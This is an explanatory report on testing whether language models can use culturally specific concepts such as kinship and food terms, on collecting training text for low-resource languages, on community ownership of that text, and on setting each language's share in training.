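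## Testing whether a model can use concepts that English has no word for

A model can write fluent Hindi and pass exams about India while confusing *tau*, a father's elder brother, with *chacha*, a father's younger brother. Both are "uncle" in English, and few exam questions depend on the difference. A concept test is designed to find such confusions. The tester chooses an area of vocabulary, works out with native speakers which distinctions their language makes, and marks those for which English has no word. The tester then writes prompts that a model cannot answer well without the distinctions, and checks whether the model can produce the right word as well as recognise it.

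### Choosing a domain and finding its gaps

The most useful domains are those that languages divide up very differently, such as family, food, colour and parts of the body. Kinship is the easiest to handle because most of its distinctions come from a few features: generation, gender, relative age, the mother's or father's side, and sometimes the speaker's gender. In *Using Linguistic Typology to Enrich Multilingual Lexicons*, Khishigsuren, Bella and colleagues (2022) used a program to generate every combination of these features, then kept only those for which they found a word in some language, either in the research literature or from native speakers. This left 198 concepts, including "father's brother's daughter, when the speaker is a woman", which is *agiitudaxtanax* in Aleut, a language of Alaska.

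One list records 37,370 gaps, or cases where a language has no word for a concept, across 699 languages. It draws on a 1970 survey of kinship systems, the online dictionary Wiktionary, and native speakers of ten languages. A program inferred a gap wherever Wiktionary had no word for a concept or for the broader concepts directly above it. Speakers of eight languages checked the inferred gaps and found 99.7% of them correct. One of the few mistakes was Hungarian *nagyszülő* (grandparent), an ordinary word that was missing from Wiktionary.

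The number of gaps depends on which phrases count as words. Khishigsuren and colleagues counted a fixed everyday phrase such as "little brother" as a word, but not a free combination such as "female cousin". Under the single-word definition that Jung and colleagues use, English has a gap for "little brother". Testers should decide which definition to use before they begin.

Testers can't generate food concepts from a short list of features, so they have to compare actual vocabularies. *Crowdsourcing Lexical Diversity* (Khalilia, Otterbacher and colleagues, 2024) did this for English and Arabic, and for Indonesian and Banjarese, a language of southern Borneo. Each worker was a native speaker of the target language and saw one word at a time from the other language, with its definition. The worker decided whether the target language had an equivalent. If it did, the worker picked it from a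 list, or typed it in if it wasn't listed. If it didn't, the software recorded a gap.

Khalilia and colleagues compared English and Arabic food terms in both directions, because starting only from English would miss Arabic concepts that English lacks. Of 2,364 English terms, 1,532 had no Arabic equivalent. Of the 906 Arabic terms left unmatched after that round, 608 had no English equivalent. Workers answered in groups of three, and the researchers reassigned any task on which agreement fell below 0.7, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A language expert then reviewed the remaining disagreements. Much depends on judgment even for concrete things like food. Workers had matched an Arabic dessert of milk, starch and sugar with "pudding", but the expert decided that "pudding" was too broad and recorded a gap.

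The reported overlap between the two food vocabularies, 27.4%, is too low. The calculation divides the number of shared concepts by the sum of the two vocabularies' sizes, which counts every shared concept twice, so even identical vocabularies would score only 50%. Counting each concept once gives about 38%.

The researchers also tried replacing the workers with GPT-4, using 50 terms in each direction that they had selected as specific to the source language. GPT-4 was right for 42% of the terms from English to Arabic, 18% from Arabic to English, 8% from Indonesian to Banjarese, and 40% from Banjarese to Indonesian. It often translated literally when it should have reported a gap. For example, it translated an Arabic expression for water and yogurt as "the two whites". Newer models would probably do better, but using a model to write the answer key for a test of models would risk including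 its own errors in the key.

### Recognising a word and producing it

Once the gaps are known, the tester can ask a model either to recognise a word, for example by choosing it from four options, or to produce it in its own text. Recognition is usually easier. Chang and Bafna (2025), in *ChiKhaPo*, measured both with word lists in 2,746 languages. They had six small open models translate words into English to test understanding, and out of English to test production. The models scored higher on understanding, and the direction of translation was among the best predictors of a model's score in a given language.

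*ChiKhaPo* covers far more languages than any test in the previous section, but it uses English to measure understanding. A model could get full marks for translating both the Swahili word for raw rice and the one for cooked rice as "rice". A concept test needs prompts for which that answer would be wrong.

### What English loses in translation

The best-known prompt of this kind is "My brother is three years younger than me", which Khishigsuren and colleagues put through Google Translate in December 2021. The Russian translation was correct, because Russian *brat*, like English *brother*, covers brothers of any age. Hungarian, Japanese, Korean and Mongolian normally use separate words for elder and younger brothers, and in all four languages the system chose the word for an elder brother. The Hungarian translation was *A bátyám három évvel fiatalabb nálam*, "My elder brother is three years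 younger than me". The Korean word, *hyeong*, also implied that the speaker was male.

Bella and colleagues attribute the mistake to word frequencies in the training text. The system chose a common word associated with "brother" without taking the rest of the sentence into account. A human translator would have no difficulty, because "younger" shows which kind of brother is meant. In Hungarian, the translator could also avoid the choice by using *testvér* (sibling), but Mongolian has no word for sibling, so a translator into Mongolian must rely on "younger".

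Khishigsuren and colleagues measured how far off each translation was by arranging the kinship concepts in a tree and counting the steps between the intended meaning and the translated one. "Elder brother" and "younger brother" are two steps apart because the path runs through "brother". Across 50 sentences, the average error was 0.34 steps for Russian, 0.38 for Japanese, 0.90 for Korean, 1.06 for Hungarian and 1.12 for Mongolian. In every language, the error was larger in sentences that involved a gap, but each language had only 6 to 19 gaps.

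These results are five years old. By 2024, according to Bella and colleagues, translation tools had begun to offer correct versions as second or third alternatives. The sentence has also appeared in several papers since then, and a current model might translate it correctly because it has seen the example, so a new test needs new sentences.

Translating through English can lose meaning even when neither the original nor the translation is in English. Bella and colleagues give the example of a French sentence about a female cousin (*cousine*) who married a tall man. French and Italian both mark a cousin's gender, but English does not, and a system that translated the sentence into Italian through English made the cousin male. The same kind of loss occurs in the English-based lexical databases described earlier. Developers translate through English because it saves work. Connecting 100 languages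 directly takes 4,950 pairings, while connecting each of the others to English takes 99.

### A measure of unevenness between languages

Losses of this kind affect some languages more than others, and Bella and colleagues call such unevenness language modelling bias. By their definition, a system is biased if it performs distinctly better in one language than in another on comparable input. Their measure of it is the ratio *b* = σ / μ introduced earlier, in which the standard deviation is

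σ = √[ Σ (*p*<sub>i</sub> − μ)² / (*N* − 1) ]

Here *p*<sub>i</sub> is the performance in language *i*, *N* is the number of languages and μ is the average performance. Suppose a model's accuracy on a concept test is 80% in one language, 70% in a second and 50% in a third. The average is 66.7%. The three scores differ from it by 13.3, 3.3 and −16.7 points, which gives a standard deviation of 15.3 points. The bias is 15.3 / 66.7, or 0.23.

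The table adds BabelNet to the three lexical databases compared earlier. Coverage is again the share of correct links that each design allows.

| Database | Basis of its list of meanings | Coverage, lowest to highest language | *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Multilingual Wordnet, first version | English | 49–68% | 0.120 |
| IndoWordNet | Hindi | 59–76% | 0.079 |
| BabelNet | No single language | 77–83% | 0.031 |
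| Open Multilingual Wordnet, second version | No single language | 86–92% | 0.023 |

The two databases without a pivot language are more even across languages and cover more. BabelNet's remaining bias comes from its inability to record that a language lacks a word. The second Open Multilingual Wordnet can record this, but has limited ways to link a broader word in one language to a narrower one in another.

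*b* is informative only alongside the average score, because a model that scored 20% in every language would have a *b* of zero. Its value also depends on whether it is calculated from accuracies or error rates. Accuracies of 80, 70 and 50% give a *b* of 0.23, while the corresponding error rates of 20, 30 and 50% give 0.46 for the same model. Bella and colleagues obtain 0.49 for Google Translate from the kinship errors above. That figure can be compared with the same calculation for other translation systems, as they suggest, but not with the figures for the databases.

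Language models' scores on this measure also depend on how much text they have seen in each language. On a set of simple questions in 12 languages, *b* was 0.31 for a small version of PaLM, an early Google model, and 0.05 for its successor, PaLM 2. The larger and better-trained model performed more evenly across the languages, but the comparison cannot separate the effect of its design from that of its training text. Separating them would require training models on equal amounts of text in every language.

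### The Universal Knowledge Core

The Universal Knowledge Core, the database of gaps introduced earlier, has a bias of zero on the 32 concepts used for the other four. This is unsurprising, because researchers from the same group compiled the test concepts and designed the database to hold exactly the kinds of link that the test contains: same meaning, broader or narrower meaning, and no word. The result confirms that the design works as intended, but it does not cover the database's contents, which Bella and colleagues themselves describe as biased.

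The database has two layers. The first is a network of about 111,000 concepts shared between languages, in which "uncooked rice", for example, sits below "rice". The second is a set of dictionaries, one for each of more than 2,100 languages, that link each language's words and gaps to the shared concepts. Gaps can also be found by comparing two languages other than English. *Lexical Diversity in Kinship Across Languages and Dialects* (2023) gives the example of "elder sibling", for which Hungarian has the word *nagytestvér* but Arabic, like English, has none.

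A dictionary can also contain local concepts, which belong to one language and do not appear in the shared network. Examples are the Japanese concept of raw brown rice and the Arabic concept of beef from an animal slaughtered in the Islamic way. Local concepts are connected to the network through broader concepts, so the compilers do not have to fit every culture's categories into one worldwide hierarchy, which may be impossible. Khalilia and colleagues say that a local concept can move into the shared network once there is evidence that at least two languages have it.

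Someone writing a concept test can use the database as a ready-made list of candidates. For instance, a search for edible corn leads to the narrower concept "boiled fresh corn", which has a word in Zuni and Hopi, two languages of the American Southwest, but not in English. However, the compilers built the shared network from an English one, Princeton WordNet, and much of it still reflects how English speakers divide up the world. They have since reworked kinship, expanding it from a few dozen concepts to more than 250. In domains they have not reworked, a tester who relied on the database alone could miss the distinctions that matter most to speakers.

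### Birthday greetings in Hindi, Tamil and Korean

In September 2026, Pardasani and Singh published the most direct test of whether language models can use such concepts, *Recognized but Not Produced*. They asked five open-weight models to write short birthday greetings and wedding invitations in Hindi, Tamil and Korean, addressed to relatives in 25 relationships, such as "father's elder brother" and "husband's sister's husband". They ran every prompt three times, which produced 4,500 texts. Two native speakers of each language checked the list of correct terms.

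Some prompts gave only a vague English word such as "uncle", to see whether a model would ask which uncle the user meant. These prompts can have several right answers, so the main results come from the prompts that stated the relationship in full. Those cover 77 combinations of relationship, language and speaker, which the paper calls cells, with six attempts at each. Two of the models also took a multiple-choice test on the same cells, with four terms to choose from.

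| Model | Wrote an accepted term | Picked the right term from four |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 72.3% | – |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 48.7% | – |
| Sarvam-M | 40.5% | – |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 35.1% | 90.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 24.2% | 77.9% |

GPT-OSS-120B gave no answer to two of the multiple-choice questions. On the remaining 75 cells, it picked the right term in 90.67% and produced it in 36.00% of its attempts. In a Hindi message to a mother's mother, it used *dadiji*, the word for a father's mother, instead of *naniji*. When Pardasani and Singh compared five pairs of relatives on the father's and mother's sides, GPT-OSS-120B was 90 points more accurate on the father's side in Hindi. The difference for GLM-5.1 was only 3 points, so a model can avoid this confusion in Hindi. In Tamil, where one word covers both relatives in four of the five pairs, the models' combined accuracy still differed by about 9 points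 between the two sides, so differences of that size are probably noise.

The five models did worst on terms for relatives by marriage. Together, they produced the right term in 4% of attempts for a husband's sister's husband and 7% for a younger sister's husband, but 58% for an elder brother's wife.

The gap between picking and producing a term is partly a product of the test. The test drew its wrong options from the whole list of kinship terms, without favoring terms close to the right one. In a published Tamil example, the question asks for a father's younger brother and the other three options are all words for women, so a model could answer correctly by knowing only which term refers to a man. GPT-OSS-120B still got it wrong. Producing a term also requires the right script. Llama-3.3-70B picked the right Korean term in all 27 cells but wrote all 162 of its Korean messages in Latin letters,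 so none of them counted. In the other languages, it picked the right term 66% of the time and produced it 37% of the time, a gap of 29 points, compared with 54 when Korean is included.

A simple program counted a message as correct if an accepted term in the native script appeared anywhere in it. The program can miss a correct term with an unlisted spelling or ending. It can also accept a message that addresses the relative wrongly but mentions the right term in an explanation. Of the 1,020 messages that passed, 31% also contained another kinship term from the list, though the other term was no doubt sometimes appropriate.

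The program also misses some errors in Korean because it ignores word boundaries. The word for a mother's father, *oe-harabeoji*, contains *harabeoji*, the word for a father's father, so a model that wrote *oe-harabeoji* where *harabeoji* was correct would still pass. The program does reject the opposite substitution, such as *halmeoni* for *oe-halmeoni*, a mother's mother. But many Koreans call their maternal grandmother *halmeoni* when speaking to her and use *oe-halmeoni* mainly when talking about her, so the rejected answer may be more natural in a birthday greeting. Nobody has yet checked a sample of the messages by hand, so the program's error rate is unknown.

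GLM-5.1 almost certainly does better than Llama-3.3-70B, even allowing for scoring errors, because the gap between their scores is so large. The benchmark includes no closed model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so the results cannot show how well the best current models do. The prompts were all in English and tested whether a model can get from an English description to a Hindi word, which is what an English-speaking user would need. A Hindi speaker would be more likely to mention a *chacha* in Hindi and expect the model to know who that is.

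### Finding gaps from embeddings

Native speakers are the best source for a list of gaps, but comparing whole vocabularies by hand is slow. In May 2026, Jung and colleagues tested whether a language model's embeddings could narrow the search. They studied emotion words, which, unlike kinship terms, have no agreed set of features. In a bilingual model's embeddings, a Korean word with a good English equivalent should lie closer to its nearest English neighbour than a Korean word without one.

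In one study, researchers took Korean and English adjectives from a dataset in which people had marked the "gap words", those with no equivalent in the other language. They placed each adjective in the sentence "I am X", or its Korean counterpart, and extracted its embedding from models trained only on those two languages. They then measured its similarity to the nearest word in the other language, correcting for words that are close to almost everything. They repeated this with different models, layers and ways of aligning the two languages. In 94% of the variants for Korean and 97% for English, gap words tended to be farther than other words from their nearest neighbour in the other language.

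A classifier then combined the similarities into a probability that a word is a gap. Its AUC was 0.81 for Korean words and 0.76 for English ones. AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen gap word above a randomly chosen ordinary word, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With a probability cut-off of 0.5, the classifier identified 18 of 19 Korean gap words and 26 of 27 English ones. It missed a Korean word with two meanings, only one of which lacks an English equivalent, and the English compound "lovesick".

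The classifier also raised many false alarms. For Korean, an AUC of 0.81 with 18 of 19 gaps caught is possible only if it flagged at least 30 of the 209 ordinary words. A similar calculation for English gives a minimum of about 50 of the 235 ordinary words. Fewer than two in five of the flagged words can therefore have been real gaps. The classifier is still useful as a first pass, since gap words made up only 8 to 10% of the lists and an expert would have fewer words to check. But with so few gap words, one or two more misses would change the hit rate noticeably. Jung and colleagues also chose some of the classifier's settings using results on the same words, which tends to make performance look better than it would be on new ones.

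A distant neighbour may have other causes. For example, the model may have seen a rare word too seldom to give it a reliable embedding, and this problem is most common in languages with little text. The method also needs a good model of both languages and a thorough word list for each. It could help a developer working on Korean, Hindi or Indonesian, but for most of the world's languages, native speakers will have to find the gaps.

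### Concepts without a single word

All these tests check for a single word, but speakers can often express a concept with a phrase instead. A model that wrote "my mother's mother" in Hindi would fail the kinship benchmark, although it would clearly have understood the relationship. The greeting would be awkward, since people do not address their grandmothers that way, but that is a different fault from confusing two relatives.

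*Translating the Untranslatable* (Bremerman, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) lists six ways of handling a word that has no equivalent. Its main example is Spanish *sobremesa*, the time people spend talking at the table after a meal. A translator can keep the Spanish word (borrowing), add an explanation to it (annotation), describe the idea in plain English (paraphrase), translate the parts literally as "over-table" (calque), substitute something with a similar effect (adaptation), or list several possible readings (options).

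The researchers had GPT-4o translate Spanish and Japanese sentences into English in each of these ways, plus once without special instructions, and asked bilingual people to rank the seven versions. Annotation ranked first on average and borrowing last. Listing options did best where English is less specific than the original, for example when the original language has separate words for different kinds of uncle. Annotation became less popular when the researchers asked people to imagine the translation in a film, since subtitles don't have room for an explanation. One weakness of the rankings is that all the judges knew the source language. Someone who had never heard of *sobremesa* might value the explanation more, or find it tiresome.

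A good test should therefore accept a clear phrase where a phrase would do, and require a single word only where speakers would use one. This makes scoring harder, because no list of accepted terms can include every adequate paraphrase. Someone who knows the language has to read the answers, or at least check a sample of a program's scores.

A model can find the right word without understanding it. It could memorize "father's younger brother" as the definition of *chacha* and still fail to draw the obvious conclusions. A stricter test would be to tell the model, entirely in Hindi, that someone's *chacha* has just turned sixty, and ask whether that person's father is older or younger than sixty. The answer depends on a *chacha* being younger than the father, but the prompt contains no English description of the word and no list of words to choose from.

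## Collecting text in languages that have little of it

A model can learn that the Hindi word *chacha* means a father's younger brother only from text in which people use it that way. Hindi speakers have put plenty of such text online, but speakers of most languages have not, so a developer has to combine web pages with books, recordings, commissioned writing and machine translations of English. These sources vary in size and in how well they preserve the distinctions that speakers make.

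### Web pages sorted by language

Most multilingual training text comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of web pages. The pages carry no reliable language labels, so a developer first runs a language identifier such as GlotLID on them. *FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025) did this for nearly 100 snapshots of the web taken between 2013 and 2024. Removing English, duplicates and low-quality pages left 5 billion documents in 1,868 combinations of language and script. Only 474 of these combinations have more than a thousand documents, and 203 have at least ten thousand.

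*HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025) presents a collection with 13 trillion tokens outside English, compared with 4.9 trillion in FineWeb2, but it covers fewer languages, about 200. English alone has 16 trillion tokens, Spanish 658 billion, Ukrainian 81 billion and Basque 3.2 billion.

Pages that speakers write for one another are the best material for teaching a model the concepts of their language. A Swahili speaker who posts a recipe writes *mchele* for uncooked rice and *wali* for cooked rice, and a model that sees enough recipes can learn the difference. Small languages have few such pages. In 70% of the FineWeb2 sets, more than half of the documents come from sites related to the Bible or Wikipedia.

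A Bible translation can capture some of a language's own concepts. If the language has separate words for elder and younger brothers, for example, the translator has to choose between them every time a brother appears. But the Bible has nothing about phones or buses, and the translation's wording follows a text in another language.

Part of the skew towards scripture comes from how text is sorted by language. For many languages, the Bible is the only clean text for training an identifier, so GlotLID recognises religious writing more readily than other writing. In the tests for *CommonLID*, it scored 93.0 out of 100 on Bible text but only 68.6 on lines from the web that native speakers had labelled. The two tests cover different sets of languages, so the scores are only roughly comparable, but the gap helps explain why older tests, which used clean text much like the training data, overstated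 how well identifiers work.

### How wrong pages swamp a rare language

An identifier can be right almost every time and still fill a rare language's set with pages in other languages. The share of correct documents in the set is

share correct = *rn* / [*rn* + *f*(*N* − *n*)]

Suppose a crawl has 5 billion documents, of which 5,000 are in a rare language. A language identifier finds all 5,000 but also mislabels one in every 100,000 of the others as being in that language. That adds about 50,000 wrong documents, so only 9% of the resulting set is correct. The assumed error rate is optimistic, since *What Language is This?* (2026) gives average rates of two to three in 100,000 for two identifiers on a large test.

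Penedo and colleagues found this problem in languages that have a well-resourced relative, where pages in the wrong language sometimes made up more than 90% of a set. For each language, they listed words that are common in it and uncommon elsewhere, then counted the documents that contained none of them. Such documents made up more than 10% of the set for roughly a third of 1,900 languages. In those languages, they deleted these documents unless the web address suggested that the page was in the right language. A manual check of three languages showed that the share of documents in the right language rose by almost 30% in some cases.

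Another warning sign is that a set's pages come from the national domains of several neighbouring countries. Somebody still has to read a sample, though. Oepen and colleagues asked native or fluent speakers of 23 languages to read an average of 348 documents per language. The table gives the plausible range for the percentage of documents with each fault.

| Language | Wrong language | Unnatural text | Menus, cut-off text and similar debris |
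|---|---|---|---|
| Bosnian | 66–75 | 3–8 | 52–62 |
| Asturian | 19–31 | 2–8 | 2–9 |
| Yoruba | 4–11 | 0–5 | 7–16 |
| Hindi | 0–4 | 1–6 | 20–33 |
| Czech | 0–1 | 24–30 | 4–7 |
| English | 0–1 | 0–5 | 29–43 |

The Bosnian set consists mostly of Serbian, which is so close to Bosnian that a model probably loses little. The Asturian set often contains Spanish, and a model trained on it would learn some Spanish distinctions as if they were Asturian. The figures for unnatural text, which includes very obvious machine translation, are less dependable, since one reader of Czech put 34% of documents in this category and another 1%.

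*Building Machine Translation Systems for the Next Thousand Languages* (2022) describes a crawl by Google researchers that collected text in 1,503 low-resource languages. The datasets ranged from one sentence in Mape to 83 million in Sabah Malay. The researchers audited 72 languages and found a median quality score of 80%. The worst datasets were mostly for close relatives of major languages, such as Moroccan Arabic and Nigerian Pidgin. Language identifiers now cover more languages but still have trouble with closely related ones.

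These faults reach finished models. *Apertus* (2025) trained an open model of the same name on all the languages in FineWeb2, but applied no further quality filter outside the 20 best-resourced languages because the others had too little text to spare. Developers can also repeat scarce text during training, which repeats its errors.

### Machine-written pages in Slovak

Bad text in the right language is harder to catch than text in the wrong language. In October 2026, Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan searched the 26.5 million Slovak documents in FineWeb2 for systematic faults (*Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*). They gave a Claude model tools for counting and sampling documents, and it wrote a simple detection rule for each suspected fault. A native speaker then labelled samples without knowing which rule had selected them, and the labels supported six of the seven rules.

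The largest problem was a content farm, a network of sites filled with machine-generated pages. It made up 5.3% of the documents and 12.3% of the words overall, and 38.7% of the documents in one crawl from early 2023. The speaker judged 14 of 19 sampled pages defective. All of these pages had passed the FineWeb2 filters, which look for repetition, odd punctuation and similar signs of poor text. Czech pages labelled as Slovak were a much smaller problem, at about 0.1%.

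The model also flagged one group of sites as possible publishers of machine translations. The speaker found only one defective page among 14, about the same rate as in a random sample. However, the speaker was judging whether each page was in Slovak and useful, so a fluent machine translation would have passed. The result therefore provides little evidence about how much translated text the Slovak set contains.

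Each run of the search cost less than three dollars, and applying the finished rules to the whole Slovak set takes under a second. Showing the same model a fixed sample of suspicious documents produced more valid rules for less than half the price. With either method, a developer needs a speaker of the language to confirm the results, and such speakers are hard to find for most of the languages in FineWeb2.

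### Wikipedia in small languages

Small Wikipedia editions may be less clean than developers often assume. *How Good is Your Wikipedia?* (2024) audited the non-English editions for duplicate articles and text in the wrong script. Most of the wrong-script text was in low-resource or extinct languages. The audit also describes articles in which translation tools had left whole sections mistranslated or untranslated. A script check cannot detect English text in an edition whose language uses the Latin alphabet, so the audit will have missed some text in the wrong language.

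*Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion* (2026) compares how Wikipedia editions present the same topics. It flags articles that editors made with Wikipedia's translation tool, as well as those created or mostly edited by accounts whose names end in "bot". It flagged 44 of 106 Swahili articles (41.5%), compared with 15% in Hindi and at most 7% in most European editions. A flagged article is not necessarily badly written, since an editor may have thoroughly corrected the translation. But Swahili Wikipedia is evidently a weaker guide to how Swahili speakers write than its size suggests.

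Even a perfect encyclopedia would contain little of the vocabulary in which languages differ most, such as the words people use to address an uncle or complain about a meal.

### Books, broadcasts and recorded speech

Novels and memoirs cover family, food and feeling well. By 2010 researchers had a collection of more than five million digitised books, roughly 4% of all those ever published, but most books are in languages with long publishing traditions. Digitised books often have outdated spelling and scanning errors, especially in scripts that the scanning software handles badly. A developer can estimate the error rate by having a speaker correct a few pages and comparing the corrected pages with the scanned text. Copyright is often a bigger obstacle to using books than the quality of the text.

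Many languages are spoken far more than they are written, so the distinctions they make are easier to find in recordings than in text. At about 150 words a minute, an hour of speech yields 9,000 words. A radio station that broadcasts eight hours of talk a day would produce about 26 million words a year, which is much less than the amount of Basque text on the web but more than many languages have online.

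Google is funding a larger effort, Project Vaani, which aims to collect more than 150,000 hours of speech from every district of India, according to ABC News' *Gates Foundation launches coalition for more representative language data sets for AI* (2026). A full transcript would contain about 1.4 billion words, divided among all the languages and dialects recorded.

Transcription is the weak point in collecting text from speech. Speech recognition makes the most mistakes in languages with little transcribed speech to learn from, and it may replace unfamiliar dialect words, which a developer wants to keep, with common ones. Developers usually check for errors by having speakers transcribe a sample by hand and counting the differences. A developer interested in concepts should count the errors on rare words separately.

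### Commissioned writing

When a concept test reveals which distinctions a model lacks, its developer can pay people to write text that uses them. Commissioned text can target these gaps more precisely than any other source. For example, family stories would show how speakers use kinship terms, and recipes would show how they use words for food.

Much commissioned text is translated. Smol, a collection in 123 languages that are rare in other datasets, consists of web text translated by professionals. It is less than a tenth the size of *CommonLID*, which has 373,230 lines. Professional translators make far fewer mistakes than machines, but their translations cover only the topics of the original text.

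Commissioned writers can also take shortcuts, such as having a chatbot produce the text. A second speaker of the language should therefore review the work and look more closely when different writers use nearly identical phrasing.

### Text translated from English

Machine translation is the quickest way to produce a lot of text in a small language. Oepen and colleagues use it to add training text for under-represented languages, starting from very high-quality English documents. The supply is limited only by computing power and by the languages that the translation system can write. (Translating a user's question into English is a separate technique, which leaves the training text unchanged.)

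Text machine-translated from English can improve language coverage by giving a model more examples of grammar and spelling, and explanations of subjects that few people have written about in the language. But it is a poor source of concepts, because every sentence is based on the distinctions made in English. An English author writes "rice" without saying whether it is cooked. If the translation system always chooses *mchele* (uncooked rice), as it did for "This rice is tasty", the model learns *mchele* as the Swahili for "rice", and *wali* (cooked rice) becomes a rare word. Words with no English equivalent may hardly appear, since nothing in the English text prompts the system to use them.

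Machine translation also narrows a language in ways unrelated to gaps. In *Losing our Tail, Again*, Vanmassenhove (2025) recalls experiments in which systems translating the English "president" into French produced the masculine *président* disproportionately often. After repeated training, the feminine plural *présidentes* disappeared. Luo and colleagues (2024) found that machine translations follow the sentence structure of the original more closely than human translations do.

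A developer can check for both problems by comparing translated text with text that speakers wrote themselves. If *wali* is much rarer in the translations, the system is probably losing the distinction. The comparison needs a reliable sample of original text, which is hard to get from the web. Vanmassenhove cites a 2024 study by Brian Thompson and colleagues that found a substantial part of the multilingual web is already machine-translated.

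### Whether rare words will disappear

Vanmassenhove builds a broader argument on this evidence. In any language, a few words are very common and most are rare. The rare words are the "tail" in her title. Language models favour likely words, so they produce fewer rare words than people do. People publish that output and developers collect it, so the next model is trained on text with fewer rare words. Researchers call the resulting decline model collapse. Vanmassenhove fears that it will eventually impoverish human language too, because people read and imitate what models write.

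Simple arithmetic shows why rare words go first. If a word makes up a share *p* of all words, the chance that it is missing from a text of *N* words is about

(1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup> ≈ e<sup>−*pN*</sup>

A word that occurs once in ten million words has a 37% chance of being absent from a text of that length, but only a 0.005% chance of being absent from a text of a hundred million words. A model trained only on the shorter text may never learn the word, and then cannot use it in the text it generates. Words are therefore most likely to be lost in languages with little text. This calculation treats words as independent and ignores the possibility that a model might assemble a form it has never seen, so it shows how words can be lost but does not predict how quickly.

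Measurements other than the translation experiments also support several steps of the argument. Shumailov and colleagues (2023) trained models repeatedly on generated data and found that unlikely events disappeared first. Guo and colleagues (2024) found that model-written text was less diverse than human text, especially in creative tasks, though training models to follow instructions increased the variety of their vocabulary. Kobak and colleagues (2024) showed that a few words, such as "delve", became much more common in medical abstracts after chatbots appeared. This is good evidence that models influence human writing, but it does not show that other words are disappearing.

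Nobody has shown that chatbots are causing rare words to disappear from a living language, and Vanmassenhove states as an assumption that minority languages face a greater risk. Experiments on collapse also exaggerate the effect to the extent that they leave out human writing, which developers still collect. Vanmassenhove acknowledges that new kinds of model might reduce the problem, and that some researchers would see a more uniform language as more efficient.

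Model collapse, in which models trained on generated text lose rare words and ideas, is a more immediate risk for languages with little human writing than for those with billions of words of it. If a language's training set consists of a Bible, a partly translated Wikipedia and machine output, many of those rare words and ideas may be missing from the start. A developer can limit the damage by labelling generated text and keeping it separate, so that it never displaces the human writing.

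### Who sets the aims and owns the text

The linguists Steven Bird and Lane Schwartz object to treating speakers mainly as a source of text or as people who check it. As Bella and colleagues summarise their case, Western researchers decide what a language needs, collect the data and deliver a tool, while speakers take no part or serve only as annotators. Bird considers this a continuation of colonialism, and both linguists call for projects that start from the community's aims.

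A language community may not want a chatbot. It might prefer material for teaching children, or recordings of its elders. It might also want no language technology at all, particularly if its members already write in a trade language such as Swahili or Hindi and keep their own for conversation. A developer who counts every added language as progress fails to account for that preference.

Two projects show how speakers can take more control. Masakhane, a network of researchers working on African languages, recruits people from the communities that speak them, or at least passes on skills where it cannot. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, has built speech recognition from recordings of its own community and sets the terms on which others may use the data.

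In LiveLanguage, the initiative behind the Universal Knowledge Core, a local institution first chooses a project's purpose, languages and subjects. It then appoints the people, keeps all intellectual property and decides whether to share the results. Bella and colleagues describe a possible project in the Italian Alps, where language teachers and students would expand the dictionaries of Ladin, Cimbrian and other minority languages for use in local schools. They argue that local control makes the work better as well as fairer, since people put more effort into something they want.

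These projects address the complaint about who sets the aims, but they are slow, and LiveLanguage produces dictionaries instead of the large amounts of text needed for pretraining. They also suit some communities better than others. Bella and colleagues point out that languages with tens of millions of speakers, such as Bengali and Hausa, usually have universities and official backing, so their speakers do not fit the model of a small, disempowered community.

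A developer therefore has to design a way of getting consent for each source. Common Crawl lets website owners opt out, but that may be little help to speakers. If most of the text in a language is a Bible translation, whoever runs the Bible site makes the decision. Asking speakers first yields less text, though it may bring in stories and recordings that were never online. Credit is also part of the arrangement. *CommonLID* offered authorship of the paper to everyone who annotated at least 100 documents, or all the documents in a language that had fewer.

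### The coalition of September 2026

On 21 September 2026, the Gates Foundation and 59 other organisations announced a joint goal that, within five years, an estimated 3.4 billion people who speak under-represented languages will be able to use AI tools in their own language and voice. The signatories listed in the Gates Foundation's *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people* (2026) include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral, the OpenAI Foundation, Masakhane, the Indian research group AI4Bharat and Senegal's telecommunications ministry.

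*Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language*, the Gates Foundation's text of the commitment, calls for collecting data with consent, opening non-proprietary data to every builder, and investing in local ownership. These aims can conflict, because a community that releases recordings under an open licence can no longer choose who uses them. LiveLanguage leaves that choice with the local institution. The commitment also promises to protect "data sovereignty", but does not explain what happens when a community wants to restrict access.

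The signatories are still working out how to govern the coalition, which they expect to take about a year. ABC News reports that a secretariat will track each signatory's promises. CODI (2026), a coalition for a multilingual internet that signed the commitment, has asked technology companies to test their systems in low-resource languages and has warned that scale matters only with follow-through. As of early December, news coverage was only about the launch and reported no results.

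The announcement recognises that dialect, idiom and cultural context can change what a sentence means. In one example from the foundation's work, a pregnant woman in Malawi says that her water has broken, which a model might translate literally into English as having "thrown away water". But the goal is measured by the number of people who can use AI tools in their language, and a fluent chatbot that treats every Swahili word as a label for an English one could meet it. The coalition's promised benchmarks will need to test for these differences in meaning if its data is to improve coverage of concepts as well as languages.

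## Setting each language's share, the tokenizer and the model size

In the collection by Oepen and colleagues, English has 5,000 times as many tokens as Basque. A developer can train on proportionally more Basque than that, but all the languages share one training budget, one list of tokens and one set of parameters. Giving more to Basque therefore means giving less to other languages or training a bigger model.

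### Temperature sampling

Developers usually set the language mixture with temperature sampling. If language *i* has *n*<sub>i</sub> tokens of text, its share of the training is

share<sub>i</sub> = *n*<sub>i</sub><sup>α</sup> / Σ<sub>j</sub> *n*<sub>j</sub><sup>α</sup>

When α is 1, each language's share is proportional to the amount of text it has, and when α is 0, all languages get equal shares. Some papers give the temperature instead, which is 1/α, so an α of 0.3 is a temperature of 3.3. The table shows the shares for three languages with 900, 90 and 10 billion tokens. The last column assumes a training budget of 1,000 billion tokens.

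| Text available | Share, α = 1 | Share, α = 0.3 | Share, α = 0 | Passes over the text, α = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 billion | 90% | 57% | 33% | 0.6 |
| 90 billion | 9% | 28% | 33% | 3 |
| 10 billion | 1% | 15% | 33% | 15 |

With α at 0.3, the model trains on at most a third of the largest language's text, but on all of the smallest language's text about 15 times.

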